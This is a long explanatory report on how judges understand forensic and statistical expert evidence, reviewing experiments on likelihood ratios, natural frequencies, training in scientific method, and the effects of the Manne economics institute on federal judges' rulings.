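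Experience did not seem to help. In a follow-up, *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by professionals and students*, van Straalen, de Poot and colleagues (2023) compared the same 269 professionals with 96 students and found no significant difference. They had expected the professionals to do better, but they offer a good explanation for why they might not, which is that professionals rarely learn of their mistakes. A judge who misreads a fingerprint report, for example, usually never finds out and can go on making the same mistake for years.

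However, the overall comparison may hide that law students did worse than students of crime investigation, while legal professionals did better than working investigators. Lawyers may learn something on the job, or the law students who become judges and prosecutors may have been better at this to begin with. A comparison of different people at one time cannot separate these two explanations.

One Dutch result is more encouraging. Rassin, Arbiyah and colleagues (2022), in *Likelihood ratios in psychological expert opinion, and their reception by professional judges*, gave 79 judges a psychologist's opinion that used likelihood ratios. They concluded that the judges' understanding was satisfactory, both by their own account and on a test. In a separate study, 39 judges liked such a report about as much as a conventional one.

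The subject may explain the difference. Rassin and colleagues illustrate the method with a police officer who says he saw a man driving a speeding car at night, while the couple in the car say that the wife drove. In a similar case, the psychologist Wagenaar had shown 210 people the female suspect in equally poor conditions, and 116 (55%) reported seeing a man. Even if witnesses always recognised a male driver as a man, the likelihood ratio would be only 100 divided by 55, or about 1.8. Most judges can picture an officer making that mistake, which helps them keep the alternative explanation in mind. The chemistry of adhesive tape is much harder to picture. The tests also differed, so the result shows that judges can understand a likelihood ratio in a suitable report, but not how they would do with DNA evidence.

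### Changing the report

If judges struggle with a laboratory's conclusion, the laboratory can reword it. The best-supported change is to use natural frequencies, which are plain counts of people from a single population, like the "10 of the 30,010" above. They leave the reader less to calculate because they already include how common the profile is.

*Communicating Statistical Information* (Hoffrage, Lindsey and colleagues, 2000) reports an experiment in Germany with 127 advanced law students and 27 professionals who would soon qualify as judges. Each participant evaluated two realistic rape case files that contained a DNA match and little other evidence. The expert in the files gave the frequency of the profile, one in a million, and the rate of false positives in laboratory tests, about 0.3%. These figures were expressed as probabilities in one file and as natural frequencies in the other.

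When the evidence was given as probabilities, 13% of the professionals and fewer than 1% of the students correctly worked out how likely it was that the defendant was the source. When it was given as natural frequencies, 68% and 44% did. According to Lindsey and colleagues, who analysed the same experiment in more detail, most wrong answers to the probability version came from two shortcuts. People either subtracted the profile's frequency from 100%, which gave them near certainty, or repeated one of the expert's figures. Extra pay for correct answers did not improve the students' results.

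The wording also changed verdicts. The professionals voted guilty in 45% of cases when they read probabilities and 32% when they read natural frequencies. For the students, the figures were 55% and 33%. The drop was probably an improvement here, though fewer convictions, like more exclusions, are not better in themselves. The files contained little besides the match, and far more participants understood its strength as evidence with natural frequencies.

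These are large effects, but 68% of 27 people is only about 18, and none of them was yet a judge. The average gain is smaller in research on all kinds of people and problems. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to about 24%.

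Other changes of format have helped less. De Keijser and colleagues gave half of their participants a version in which the expert marked the strength of the evidence with a cross on a line, but this made no difference to understanding. The cross is just another label and does not show where the strength comes from.

Wording can also mislead in either direction. Lindsey and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler in which mock jurors read one of two equivalent statements about a match. Some read that the suspect would have a 0.1% chance of matching if he were not the source, and most of them were 99% certain that he was the source. Others read that one in a thousand people in Houston who were not the source would also match, and more than a third of them were 99% certain that he was *not* the source. The first wording led jurors towards the prosecutor's fallacy and the second towards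 something like the defence lawyer's fallacy, so each side in a trial has a motive to choose the version that suits it.

Many reports contain no numbers to convert. For faces, shoe prints and much other evidence, experts lack the data for a precise ratio, so they use a scale of phrases, and readers attach their own numbers to the phrases. In the 2008 Dutch study, nearly half of the participants who were asked saw no need for numbers. Among the rest, forensic staff often chose 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 for the five phrases, while judges and lawyers often chose 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A judge who reads the top phrase as "five times more likely" would greatly undervalue strong evidence.

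An expert may choose a phrase that overstates the evidence. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports a likelihood ratio of about 27 for one pair of photographs. Most examiners had reported "strong support" that the pair showed the same person, a phrase that a European scale reserves for ratios of 10,000 or more. A judge who had learned that scale and applied it would have overvalued the evidence by a factor of at least 370. No course for judges can correct the examiners' error, but a good one would teach judges to ask what data support the phrase.

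### Training the reader

Reports that use natural frequencies help judges only while they are reading those reports. In the German experiment, half of the participants read the natural-frequency file first and then, almost immediately, saw the same statistics as probabilities. They still could not work out the answer. To understand a report that gives only probabilities, a judge has to learn to convert them into natural frequencies.

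People can quickly learn to turn probabilities into counts. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes a trial in which Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer gave two groups a computer tutorial. One group learned to turn probabilities into counts and draw them as a grid or a branching tree, while the other learned to put the probabilities into Bayes' rule. All the test problems used probabilities, so the first group had to convert them to counts without help.

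| Correct answers | Before training | Straight after | Five weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to convert to counts | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Learned the formula | 0% | about 65% | about 20% |

Both tutorials would have looked successful if participants had been tested only on the last day. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* summarises a classroom study by Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage with a similar result. After two months, students who had practised with trees were almost three times as accurate as those who had learned the formula. Fenwick and colleagues, however, conclude from the wider research that people can learn and retain either approach.

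For the DNA example, a judge would start the tree with 10 million people and split them into the 10 who have the profile and the 9,999,990 who do not. The laboratory reports a match for all 10 and, by mistake, for about 30,000 of the others. The judge can then see that only 10 of the roughly 30,010 people with a reported match have the profile. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* describes a one-hour session that taught medical students, in groups of up to 20, to draw such trees using tests from their current coursework. A session for judges could similarly use reports from their own courts.

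None of these trials involved sitting judges. The US National Institute of Justice's *Online DNA Training Targets Lawyers, Judges* describes a course with at least 15 modules, on topics from testing after conviction to emerging trends. But controlled evaluations of what judges learn from courses in DNA or statistics are very hard to find, and CSAFE describes the effectiveness of additional forensic training for judges as unknown. Such evaluations need not be difficult. *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students' estimation* describes a randomised trial at two South Korean medical schools that needed only two 15-minute videos and tests before, straight after and one month later. The last test included problems from outside medicine, to see whether students could apply the method elsewhere.

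The closest evidence about real judges comes from comparing those who had taken a course with those who had not. In the 2008 Dutch study, 45% of the judges and lawyers had recently taken a course on how experts word their conclusions, but it made no detectable difference to their scores. Age, experience, reading and courses together explained only 3% of the variation in scores. De Roo and colleagues likewise found no link between courses in Bayesian statistics and how participants rated forensic reports. These comparisons are a poor test of any particular course, because they combine good and bad courses, and judges who found the subject hard may have been the most likely to enrol. Still, they suggest that the available courses were not producing large, lasting gains.

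Forensic staff who had taken their institute's own course did better than colleagues who had not, though most course-takers still missed the prosecutor's fallacy. With the tape report, 45% of course-takers recognised it, against 27% of the others. With the face report, the figures were 43% and 7%, but only about 15 people had not taken the course, so the 7% is a single person. Practice also seemed to matter. Of the 28 people who had taken the course and also wrote their own conclusions in this form, 64% recognised the fallacy in the tape report.

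De Keijser and colleagues concluded that more mathematics would not help, partly because science students in a preliminary study had done no better than law students. They also argued that teaching the likelihood ratio together with Bayes' rule makes the ratio harder to grasp. Some judges refuse to put a number on the prior odds of guilt. If a course seems to demand one, they may stop listening before they understand what the expert is reporting. That is a good reason not to start with Bayes' rule, but judges who never see how the prior odds change the probability of guilt will find it hard to understand why the prosecutor's fallacy is wrong. A teacher can show the same likelihood ratio leading to a 9% probability of guilt in one invented case and 99% in another, without asking anyone to calculate the odds in a real trial.

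Even a judge who has mastered all this cannot settle every dispute. In *LTDNA Evidence on Trial*, a study of how UK courts handle DNA from very small samples, Roberts (2016) doubts that courtroom explanations can equip anyone to decide between genuine experts with years of practice. A short course is unlikely to do so either. Dutch courts employ advisers with academic training in forensic science to help judges interpret the reports. A judge with such an adviser needs to know enough probability to recognise when a conclusion looks wrong and ask for help.

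## Whether trained judges screen expert evidence better

Few researchers have tested whether judges who understand control groups and error rates are better at telling sound expert evidence from unsound. The most direct evidence comes from Kovera and McAuliff's Florida experiment, in which judges with some scientific training rated research a little more accurately than judges without any. In a national survey, judges with more forensic training reported excluding more evidence, but there was no sign that they knew better what to exclude. The trained judges in both studies had already had their training, often by choice, so neither study can show how a new course would affect the way judges screen evidence.

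### One harassment case in eight versions

Each judge in Kovera and McAuliff's experiment read a short account of a lawsuit over a hostile workplace and a description of the testimony the plaintiff's expert wanted to give. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera explains that the expert was a social psychologist who relied on her own study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. The judges said whether they would admit the testimony and why, and rated its quality.

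A sound study of this kind would show suggestive material to some men and neutral material to others. Someone who did not know which material each man had seen would then record how the men behaved towards a woman. Kovera and McAuliff wrote one valid version of the study and three flawed ones. Each came in two forms, one published in a peer-reviewed journal and one not, making eight in all.

*Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013), a dissertation that Kovera supervised, reports how many judges cited the planted flaw as a reason for exclusion. The table shows those figures beside the admission rates.

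| Version of the study | What the flaw means in a study like this | Would admit it | Named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | No flaw | 17% | – |
| No control group | Every man saw the suggestive material, so nobody knows how they would have behaved without it | 11% | 8% |
| Confound | Something else also differed between the groups, such as who interviewed the men | 17% | 13% |
| Experimenter bias | The experimenter knew which men had seen the material and could have treated them differently | 24% | 9% |

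The differences in admission rates were not statistically significant. Judges admitted the three flawed versions about 17% of the time on average, the same rate as the valid one, so as a group they did not distinguish flawed research from valid research. Most of those who excluded a flawed study did so for reasons other than the flaw, and would presumably have excluded a valid study too.

### Where training made a difference

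Kovera and McAuliff also recorded whether the judges had any scientific training. Trained and untrained judges differed in how they rated two of the four versions.

| Version of the study | Trained judges' ratings compared with untrained judges' |
|---|---|
| Valid | Higher |
| Confound | Lower |
| No control group | No difference |
| Experimenter bias | No difference |

Trained judges rated the valid study higher and the confounded study lower than untrained judges did. This suggests that they were better at telling the two apart, not more suspicious of experts in general, since general suspicion would have lowered their rating of the valid study too. The gap between the valid study and the other two flawed studies was probably a little wider as well, but only because trained judges rated the valid study higher. They were no harder on a missing control group or a biased experimenter than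 untrained judges were.

Training helped with the confound but not with the missing control group, which is odd because a missing control group is usually easier to spot. Austin reviews experiments in which mock jurors noticed one but overlooked confounds and experimenter bias. Judges with a general grasp of research methods should have noticed it too.

Chance might explain part of this pattern. If training had no effect, four comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. But they would produce two only about 1% of the time, so the trained judges probably did differ from the others in some way. It is less certain which flaws they were better at spotting, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with trained and untrained judges.

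The differences were also in judges' ratings of a study, which are only one step towards a ruling. More than four-fifths of the judges would have excluded the testimony, which left little room for training to affect their decisions. Austin concludes that judges are reluctant to admit psychological testimony, however valid it is. Trained judges could recognise a good study and still exclude it, perhaps because they think jurors can understand harassment without a psychologist's help. An effect on rulings would be easier to detect with testimony that about half of untrained judges would admit.

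Kovera and McAuliff also found that the judges' decisions correlated with their views of how well jurors can evaluate science and how well cross-examination and opposing experts expose its flaws. A judge who expects a good cross-examination may be willing to admit a doubtful study, and a course on research methods would not change that expectation.

### Training that judges chose for themselves

The researchers assigned each judge a version of the study to read, but the judges had chosen for themselves whether to get scientific training. A selection effect could therefore explain the trained judges' better ratings. A student who enjoys finding flaws in arguments may be drawn to science courses, and might have spotted a confound even without taking them.

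There is some evidence that training itself can produce the skill. Austin cites a 1988 study by Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett of how well graduate students apply statistical and methodological rules to everyday events and scientific studies. Psychology students improved during their degrees, while law students did not. Both groups had chosen demanding graduate courses, so what they studied likely explains the difference.

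But psychology students work with research methods for years. Kovera points out that many doctoral programmes require semester-long courses in the subject, and doubts that anyone should be surprised when laypeople fail to learn it during a trial. A judicial seminar lasts longer than a cross-examination, but its length is still much closer to that of a cross-examination than to that of a doctorate.

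"Any previous scientific training" is also a broad category. If some of the trained judges in Florida had science degrees and others had attended a short seminar, the degrees could have produced the whole difference. The Florida result is a reason to test a three-day course properly, but it does not show how much the course would help.

### More forensic training, more exclusions

The law professor Brandon Garrett and colleagues looked at more practical training in their survey, published in 2021, in which judges rated the reliability of different forensic methods. The 164 judges came from 39 states, and all had attended programmes at the National Judicial College.

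Their forensic training varied widely in content, length and date. CSAFE reports that about 77% had studied the legal standards for admitting forensic evidence, but only 24% had studied statistical methods. About 30% had more than a week of forensic training in total, and a few had last studied the subject as undergraduates.

Garrett and colleagues found no association between judges' training and how reliable they thought the various forensic methods were. Judges with more training did say they were more familiar with statistical methods and found it easier to locate resources for evaluating forensic evidence. They were also more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers and reported ruling a higher percentage of evidence inadmissible.

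The courses may have taught judges something even though more training was not associated with different reliability ratings. Every judge in the survey had attended the college, so the researchers could compare only more training with less. Judges also need very little training to learn that DNA is more trustworthy than bitemarks, so a second or third course might improve how they assess individual reports without changing those ratings.

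### Stricter judges or better ones

The higher exclusion rate does not show whether the better-trained judges were better at screening evidence or only stricter. Their training gives some reason to suspect that they were only stricter, because about three times as many judges had studied the legal standards as had studied statistics. A course on the standards may well persuade judges to question experts more closely without equipping them to evaluate the answers. That would explain why the survey found a stronger sense of the gatekeeping role and more exclusions among the better-trained judges, but no difference in views about which methods work.

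It is also possible that the training did not cause the exclusions. In *Judicial Gatekeeping*, a study of Oklahoma trial judges, Eckerd (2026) points out that judges can meet their continuing education requirement without studying forensic science. A judge who already worries about bad forensic evidence and excludes more of it has the most reason to sign up. So does a judge who hears many criminal cases, who may exclude more evidence simply because the parties raise more challenges.

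The exclusion figures are rough because they come from the judges' own estimates. According to CSAFE, the judges said that, on average, 37.4% of their past cases had involved forensic evidence, 14.7% had included an admissibility hearing, and they had ruled forensic evidence inadmissible in 13.5%. If the last two figures refer to the same pool of cases, the judges reported nearly as many exclusions as hearings. Perhaps they often excluded evidence without a hearing, or perhaps they had different cases in mind for the two questions. Judges who take pride in being gatekeepers may also remember their exclusions better than other judges do.

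Some funders might welcome more exclusions even if judges became no better at choosing what to exclude. Defence lawyers often can't afford to hire an expert, so weak forensic evidence can reach a jury without a serious challenge. Nobody has measured how much of the forensic evidence that lawyers challenge is unsound. If four-fifths of it were, a judge who became equally stricter with all of it would exclude four unsound items for every sound one, and many people would accept that. The argument depends entirely on that share, and it fails in a court where most of the challenged evidence is sound.

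Judges who have learned that a method is weak may still feel bound by precedent to admit it, so training could fail to change their rulings. In Eckerd's survey of 35 judges, 91% named case law as their main resource on forensic science. Eckerd gives the example of Robert Lee Stinson, who was convicted in Wisconsin on bitemark evidence in the 1980s and spent more than two decades in prison before DNA proved his innocence. Wisconsin judges can still cite the decision that admitted the bitemark evidence.

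Of the Oklahoma judges who had received some training, 48% called it definitely useful to their work. About nine in ten of all the Oklahoma judges thought they probably or definitely needed more. Eckerd did not test whether the trained judges ruled differently.

### A second experiment, with an intelligence test

Chorn and Kovera's 2019 experiment is the closest successor to the Florida study. Its 111 judges were much more willing than the Florida judges to admit the psychologist's testimony, but their rulings did not reflect its quality either. The two experiments suggest that judges' strictness depends heavily on the kind of testimony, and that judges have trouble spotting flaws whether they are strict or lenient.

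One of the two flaws was fairly mild. According to Austin's dissertation, which reports the attorney part of the experiment, the less reliable intelligence test had moderate consistency scores and the better test had high ones. A judge could reasonably admit testimony based on a moderately consistent test and let the jury decide how much weight to give it.

The judges' indifference to the other flaw is harder to excuse. The psychologist knew what result to expect. In the version of the case that the researchers later filmed for mock jurors, she had tested only children whom school officials already suspected of needing remedial classes.

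The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest ability to tell the versions apart. The 111 judges were spread evenly over three versions, so about 37 read each one. With two groups of that size, the chance of detecting a fall in the admission rate from 80% to 50% is about four in five, but the chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 65% is only about one in three. Comparing trained with untrained judges would split each group again. If a third of the judges had scientific training, only about 12 trained judges would have read each version.

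Chorn and Kovera also invited the judges to write questions for the expert, which is closer to what a judge does at a hearing. According to Palo Alto University, a small percentage wrote questions that would have elicited information about the test's reliability or validity. The judges never received answers, so the experiment did not test whether asking questions would have improved their rulings.

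The researchers conclude that their results make training judges more important. Poor performance makes that a sensible reaction, but it is not evidence that training would help. In their project report on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, they treat the question as open and call for research on how to train judges to reason scientifically.

### Lessons that researchers have tried on jurors

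No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned half of a group of judges to a course in scientific method and then compared how the two halves ruled on sound and unsound evidence. The evidence that such courses improve gatekeeping comes instead from an experiment in which the judges had chosen their own training and from a survey that relied on judges' memories.

Researchers have run similar experiments with mock jurors, using parts of the trial to teach them. In Chorn and Kovera's second experiment, 192 mock jurors watched a filmed trial about the intelligence test. Half heard a cross-examination that explained what makes a psychological test valid and reliable and applied those ideas to the test in the case. The other half heard no such questions.

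Jurors who had heard the lesson were no better at evaluating the flawed testing, regardless of whether a judge or a lawyer asked the questions. Yet according to the project report, jurors could generally recognise which kind of test the psychologist had used. They had taken in the facts about the flaw, but their view of the evidence did not change. A judge could likewise learn about such flaws in a course and still not evaluate evidence any differently.

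Other lessons for jurors had mixed results. In an experiment Kovera describes for the Association for Psychological Science, an informed cross-examination helped jurors see the problem with a missing control group. An opposing expert usually had a worse effect, because jurors came to doubt both experts whatever the quality of the research. The researchers detected this only because they had tested jurors on good research as well as bad. A course for judges could likewise make them stricter without making them more accurate.

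The opposing expert did help when a visual demonstration showed jurors the flaws in the other expert's study and how each one undermined the conclusion. This may be the most useful finding for anyone who teaches judges, since it suggests that people need to see, step by step, how a flaw affects the conclusion. But judges have more time and more practice with experts than jurors do, and they lack the reassurance that jurors may take from knowing that a judge has already admitted the evidence.

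The Florida judges' decisions were related to their confidence in cross-examination, which suggests that this confidence influences rulings. In the juror experiments, however, cross-examination often failed to help jurors even when researchers had written the questions. Practising lawyers would probably do worse. When Kovera and colleagues asked attorneys how they would cross-examine the expert in the harassment case, the attorneys rarely mentioned the flaws in her study, and they questioned the validity of the sound version as often as that of the flawed ones. A course could present these results to judges in an hour. Judges who had been admitting doubtful studies in the hope that a lawyer would expose the flaws might then look more closely at the studies.

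## How economics courses changed judges' rulings

The best evidence that a course can change what judges do in court comes from an intensive economics course that almost half of US federal judges attended between 1976 and 1998. Researchers have compared the judges' rulings before and after it. After the course, judges wrote more like economists, sent more offenders to prison and may have voted against government agencies more often. It is much harder to tell whether their rulings got better.

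### Two weeks of economics by the beach

Henry Manne, a leader of the law-and-economics movement, founded the Economics Institute for Federal Judges in 1976. The movement assesses legal rules largely by their economic efficiency. In its account of negligence, for example, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. If a $1,000 guard rail would prevent a 5% chance of a $50,000 injury, the expected loss is $2,500, so an owner who left out the rail was negligent.

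The course lasted two weeks, or three in its early years, according to *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024). Judges studied supply and demand, property rights, contracts, monopoly, regulation and some basic statistics. Manne's Law and Economics Center paid all their expenses at a beachside hotel, where they could bring their families. A New York Times reporter described 19 judges taking classes six days a week, from 9 a.m. until 10 p.m. or later on some days.

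The teachers included Milton Friedman, the best-known free-market economist of the time, and liberals such as Paul Samuelson. But George Priest, who taught there regularly, said that Manne "did not provide for too much balance", because he gave the liberals topics where their politics hardly mattered. A former director recalled that Samuelson usually lectured on personal investment. Another economist, Orley Ashenfelter, explained how to predict wine prices from the weather and then held a tasting.

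### Comparing judges who went at different times

Even before the course, judges who attended used more economic language than judges on the same court who never attended. Ash and colleagues therefore excluded judges who never attended from their main analysis and compared judges who attended in different years, a form of difference-in-differences.

The comparison group included judges who had attended the course years earlier and judges who had not yet attended. Including the earlier attenders assumes that the course was no longer changing their rulings. Ash and colleagues checked this assumption and found little evidence against it.

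The method works best if the year a judge attended depended partly on luck, and there is some reason to think it did. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, so the organisers admitted judges in order of application and moved latecomers to a later session. Among judges who attended, the appointing president's party did not predict the year they went, although older judges tended to go earlier. Courts also assign most cases to judges at random, so trained judges should have received the same mix of cases as their colleagues. However, some judges may have applied when their views were already changing.

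The researchers used about 200,000 published appeal decisions from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003. The table shows their main estimates, where "short run" means within six years of attendance for appeal judges and within about five for trial judges.

| Change after the course | Short run | All years | Short run, counting every case equally |
|---|---|---|---|
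| Economic language in appeal opinions (standard deviations) | +0.36 | +0.03 (could be chance) | +0.10 (could be chance) |
| Appeal judges' votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 points | +17 points | −1 point (could be chance) |
| Trial judges' use of prison sentences | +6 points | +5 points | +7 points |

### Economic concepts without the statistics

To measure economic language, the researchers started with a list of terms such as "externalities", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". Judges rarely use these exact words, so counting them would miss most economic reasoning. The researchers instead trained a program on a large body of opinions to identify which words tend to appear in similar contexts. In such a model, "markets" is closer to "economics" than "constitution" is. The researchers then scored each opinion by how close its overall wording was to the terms on the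 list.

After the course, the score rose by about 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a typical opinion from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. The effect was roughly twice as large in courts and years with few trained judges, so the course probably changed judges most where its ideas were new.

The rise does not seem to have lasted, as the estimate over judges' whole careers is close to zero. That may be partly because the comparison judges later took the course too, and because economics was already spreading through law schools and courts. A second measure, which scored opinions by how much they resembled those in labour and regulation cases, showed a small lasting increase. When every opinion counted equally, the main short-run estimate fell to 0.10, which could be due to chance. The researchers think this is because courts decided more cases in later years, when the effect was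 weaker.

Ash and colleagues also counted statistical terms, such as "median", "standard deviation" and "standard error", in judges' opinions. Judges did not use these terms more after the course, and may have used them less. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who attended two of Manne's seminars, nevertheless thanked him for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses".

This may be the study's most important result for anyone planning a course on expert evidence. A judge can learn to ask what a regulation costs without learning to ask whether an expert's estimate of that cost is sound. Word counts are a rough measure, since a judge can question a study without using its jargon. But the result is plausible, because statistics was a small part of the curriculum and judges may mostly have learned what their teachers spent the most time on.

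### Votes against agencies

The law-and-economics movement was especially critical of labour and environmental regulation, so the researchers looked at appeals involving agencies such as the National Labor Relations Board and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). After the course, judges became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against the agency, with a margin of error that puts the increase between about 3 and 29 points.

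The true effect was probably smaller than 16 points. Across all the judges in the data, 87% of votes in these cases went against the agency, and a rise from that average could be at most 13 points. The estimate could be larger if the trained judges started below the average or if the comparison judges' rate was falling, but 16 points is still close to the maximum possible.

Another doubt is that judges were already becoming more likely to vote against these agencies in the three years before they attended. Some may have signed up because they were turning against regulation. When the researchers allow for each judge's own long-term trend or for how many colleagues had attended, this earlier trend disappears and the effect of the course remains. They still do not rule out that the course reinforced a shift that had already begun.

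The estimate also depends heavily on how the researchers weight cases. The main analysis gives each year of a judge's votes the same weight, so a year with one agency case counts as much as a year with twenty. When every vote counts equally, the course has no detectable effect. Limiting the most extreme weights reduces the estimate to about 12 points, which is significant only at the 10% level. Weighting years equally is reasonable for estimating how the average judge responded, but weighting votes equally is better for estimating whether the course changed the outcome of a typical case.

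In a smaller set of cases, legal researchers had classified each vote by hand as liberal or conservative. The share of conservative votes in labour and regulation cases rose by 30 points in the short run, but that estimate is based on only 800 votes. The estimate for all years is 5 points and could be zero. Ash and colleagues use the 5-point estimate to calculate that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in judicial conservatism since the 1970s, so that share could also be zero. Judges' votes in other kinds of cases did not change detectably.

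### Prison sentences

The result for criminal sentences is in some ways stronger. After the course, trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted offender to prison, compared with an average of 44% in the data. The estimate is about the same when every sentence counts equally and when judges who never attended are included. Sentences also grew about 20% longer in the short run, though that figure is less certain. No trend was visible before the course, but the prison result fails a stricter test that allows for nonlinear trends.

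Manne's course did not emphasise criminal law. Judges may have drawn their own conclusions from the economic theory of deterrence, which holds that severe punishment can make up for a low chance of being caught. Economics could equally have led them to use prison less, since prison is expensive for taxpayers and stops people from working. The researchers could not predict whether the course would make sentences harsher or more lenient. A course can therefore affect rulings on subjects it barely covers, and an evaluator who checked only labour and antitrust cases would have missed this effect.

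The rise was 8 points for crimes unrelated to drugs and about 5 points for drug crimes. Ash and colleagues suggest that the smaller rise for drug crimes reflects the influence of teachers such as Friedman, who always began his lectures with the case for legalising recreational drugs. But both estimates are uncertain, and the 3-point difference could easily be chance.

### Fewer appeals in simple antitrust cases

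None of these results shows whether trained judges made fewer mistakes. Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, tried to find out by studying appeals in antitrust law, which deals with monopolies, mergers and price fixing. Antitrust judges often have to choose between two economists with conflicting calculations. In a survey they cite, only 24% of 42 antitrust economists thought judges usually understood the economic issues.

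Baye and Wright collected 714 antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006 and checked whether the judge in each case had attended an economics course run by Manne's centre. They called a case complex if the judge's opinion contained at least one of 14 terms, such as "regression", "economist" or "expert report". By that definition, 222 decisions were complex and 492 were simple.

The losing side appealed 22.7% of trained judges' decisions and 35.5% of untrained judges' decisions. After adjusting for the year, the type of case, the type of plaintiff and the court, Baye and Wright found that training reduced appeals by about 11 percentage points in simple cases but had no detectable effect in complex ones. They concluded that basic economics helps judges with simple cases but is not enough for complex ones. Judges' previous experience of antitrust cases made no detectable difference.

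The evidence is thinner than the 714 decisions suggest. Baye and Wright write that 128 judges in their sample had attended the courses, but their tables imply that 128 is the number of decisions by those judges. Only 97 of those decisions came after the judge's training. The effect in simple cases is significant only at the 10% level. In complex cases, the estimate is a 9-point increase in appeals, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm.

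The raw difference in appeal rates is also misleading. The untrained group includes 73 decisions by administrative judges at the Federal Trade Commission, an enforcement agency that holds its own hearings. None of these judges had taken the course, and parties appealed 92% of their decisions, mostly for reasons unrelated to economics. Without these decisions, the appeal rate for untrained judges falls to about 28%, and the difference between trained and untrained judges shrinks from 13 percentage points to 5, which could be due to chance. Baye and Wright repeated their adjusted analysis without these judges and still found an appeal rate about 9.5 points lower for trained judges in simple cases, again significant only at the 10% level.

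#### Whether appeals measure mistakes

Baye and Wright argue that appeals are a good sign of error because they cost money. A company that has hired its own economists is well placed to know whether the judge got the economics wrong, and is unlikely to pay for a hopeless appeal. That is plausible, but companies also appeal because a lot of money is at stake, and they drop good appeals when they settle. Baye and Wright had no direct measure of the stakes.

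A more serious problem is that the losing side appeals when it expects the appeal court to disagree with the judge, whether or not it thinks the judge was wrong. By 1990 the course had trained 67 federal appeal judges. If trial judges learned to see antitrust cases the way those appeal judges did, their rulings would attract fewer appeals even if the shared view was mistaken. Reversals have the same weakness as a measure, and there were very few of them. Appeal courts reversed 3 of the 22 decisions by trained judges that they reviewed (14%), compared with 24% for untrained judges.

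Training may affect which cases are classified as simple or complex. Baye and Wright classified each case by the words in the judge's opinion, and Ash and colleagues found that the course changed judges' words. If a trained judge discusses an "economist" or "economic analysis" in an easy case, the case is classified as complex. This could make training look more or less useful in simple cases than it is.

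Baye and Wright also did not compare the same judges before and after the course. The sample contains only about 31 decisions by judges who attended later, too few for a useful comparison. Adjusting for judges' party and advanced degrees did not change the result. But judges who choose to spend two weeks studying economics may be more careful in ways that party and degrees don't reflect.

Wright also worked at George Mason University, which by then housed the Law and Economics Center. The paper thanks a former director of the course, one of its best-known teachers, and Manne for their comments. Such ties are common in a small field and do not make the findings wrong, but they are a good reason for researchers without them to repeat the study.

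### The dispute over who paid

Businesses and conservative foundations paid for much of the course. Manne later recalled asking eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, in a letter that "related it heavily to antitrust", and all eleven paid. In 1980 the Washington Post reported that the centre had 105 corporate contributors, at least one of which almost always had a case before a federal judge. Donors over the years included Exxon, Ford, General Electric and Pfizer.

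Critics called such seminars junkets and accused the organisers of indoctrinating judges in free-market economics. The Community Rights Counsel, a small environmental group, built a public database of judges' trips from their financial disclosures. Baye and Wright used the database to find out which judges had been trained. By 2008 opponents had proposed legislation that would have effectively barred private funding for training federal judges.

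Ash and colleagues report that Manne admitted judges in order of application partly so that nobody could accuse him of recruiting particular judges on behalf of donors. Supporters could point out that the course attracted appointees of both parties, that its economics was mainstream and that many judges praised it. Robert Carter, a trial judge who described himself as a social progressive, thought his teachers had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he said the course had taught him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain.

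It is unclear whether the donors got what they paid for. In antitrust cases, the subject of Manne's letter, Ash and colleagues estimate that the course changed judges' votes by about 1 point in the short run, with a margin of error of about 30 points either way. Critics can object to the funding even if no donor won a particular lawsuit. If a course can change how judges vote on regulation, regulated companies have an interest in what it teaches, and the public has an interest in knowing who pays for it. The estimated effect on judges' votes in agency cases is uncertain, but it makes this argument harder to dismiss.

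### Better reasoning or persuasion

Supporters of the course can argue that it improved judges' reasoning. A judge who has learned to count the costs of a regulation may notice when an agency has ignored them. In a 1993 case, for example, the EPA wanted local companies to pay for a new water supply after groundwater was contaminated. Judge E. Grady Jolly, who had taken the course, rejected the plan as "arbitrary and capricious". If agencies had often failed to justify their decisions, better-informed judges would vote against them more often. The lack of change outside economic cases also fits this explanation, since a course that simply made judges more conservative should have affected their votes on civil rights too.

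The other reading is that the course persuaded judges to share its teachers' politics. Their votes moved in the direction the law-and-economics movement favoured, but their opinions did not use more statistical language. Later judges did not cite those opinions more often, though they might have if the opinions had become more useful. Republican appointees who took the course also became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. The centre kept sending judges reading material and inviting them to events, so the course may not have caused all the change.

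Ash and colleagues suggest that the course persuaded judges because economics is rigorous. An economist with a reputation to protect can't invent a convenient answer, so judges have some reason to listen even if they suspect a bias. This seems right, and it means that a course can improve judges' reasoning and change their politics at the same time. The course taught the economics of the 1970s. Some later research suggests that swift and certain punishment may deter crime more than severe punishment does, so a judge who learned the older theory and imposed harsher sentences may have applied it correctly and still been wrong about the effects of those sentences.

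Like an exclusion rate, the number of votes against agencies can't show whether the course improved judges' reasoning or only changed their politics. To find out, researchers could ask economists to rate how well the agency had justified its decision in a sample of cases, without telling them how the court ruled. If the course improved judges' reasoning, trained judges should vote against more of the badly justified decisions but not more of the well justified ones. If it only changed their politics, they would vote against more of both.

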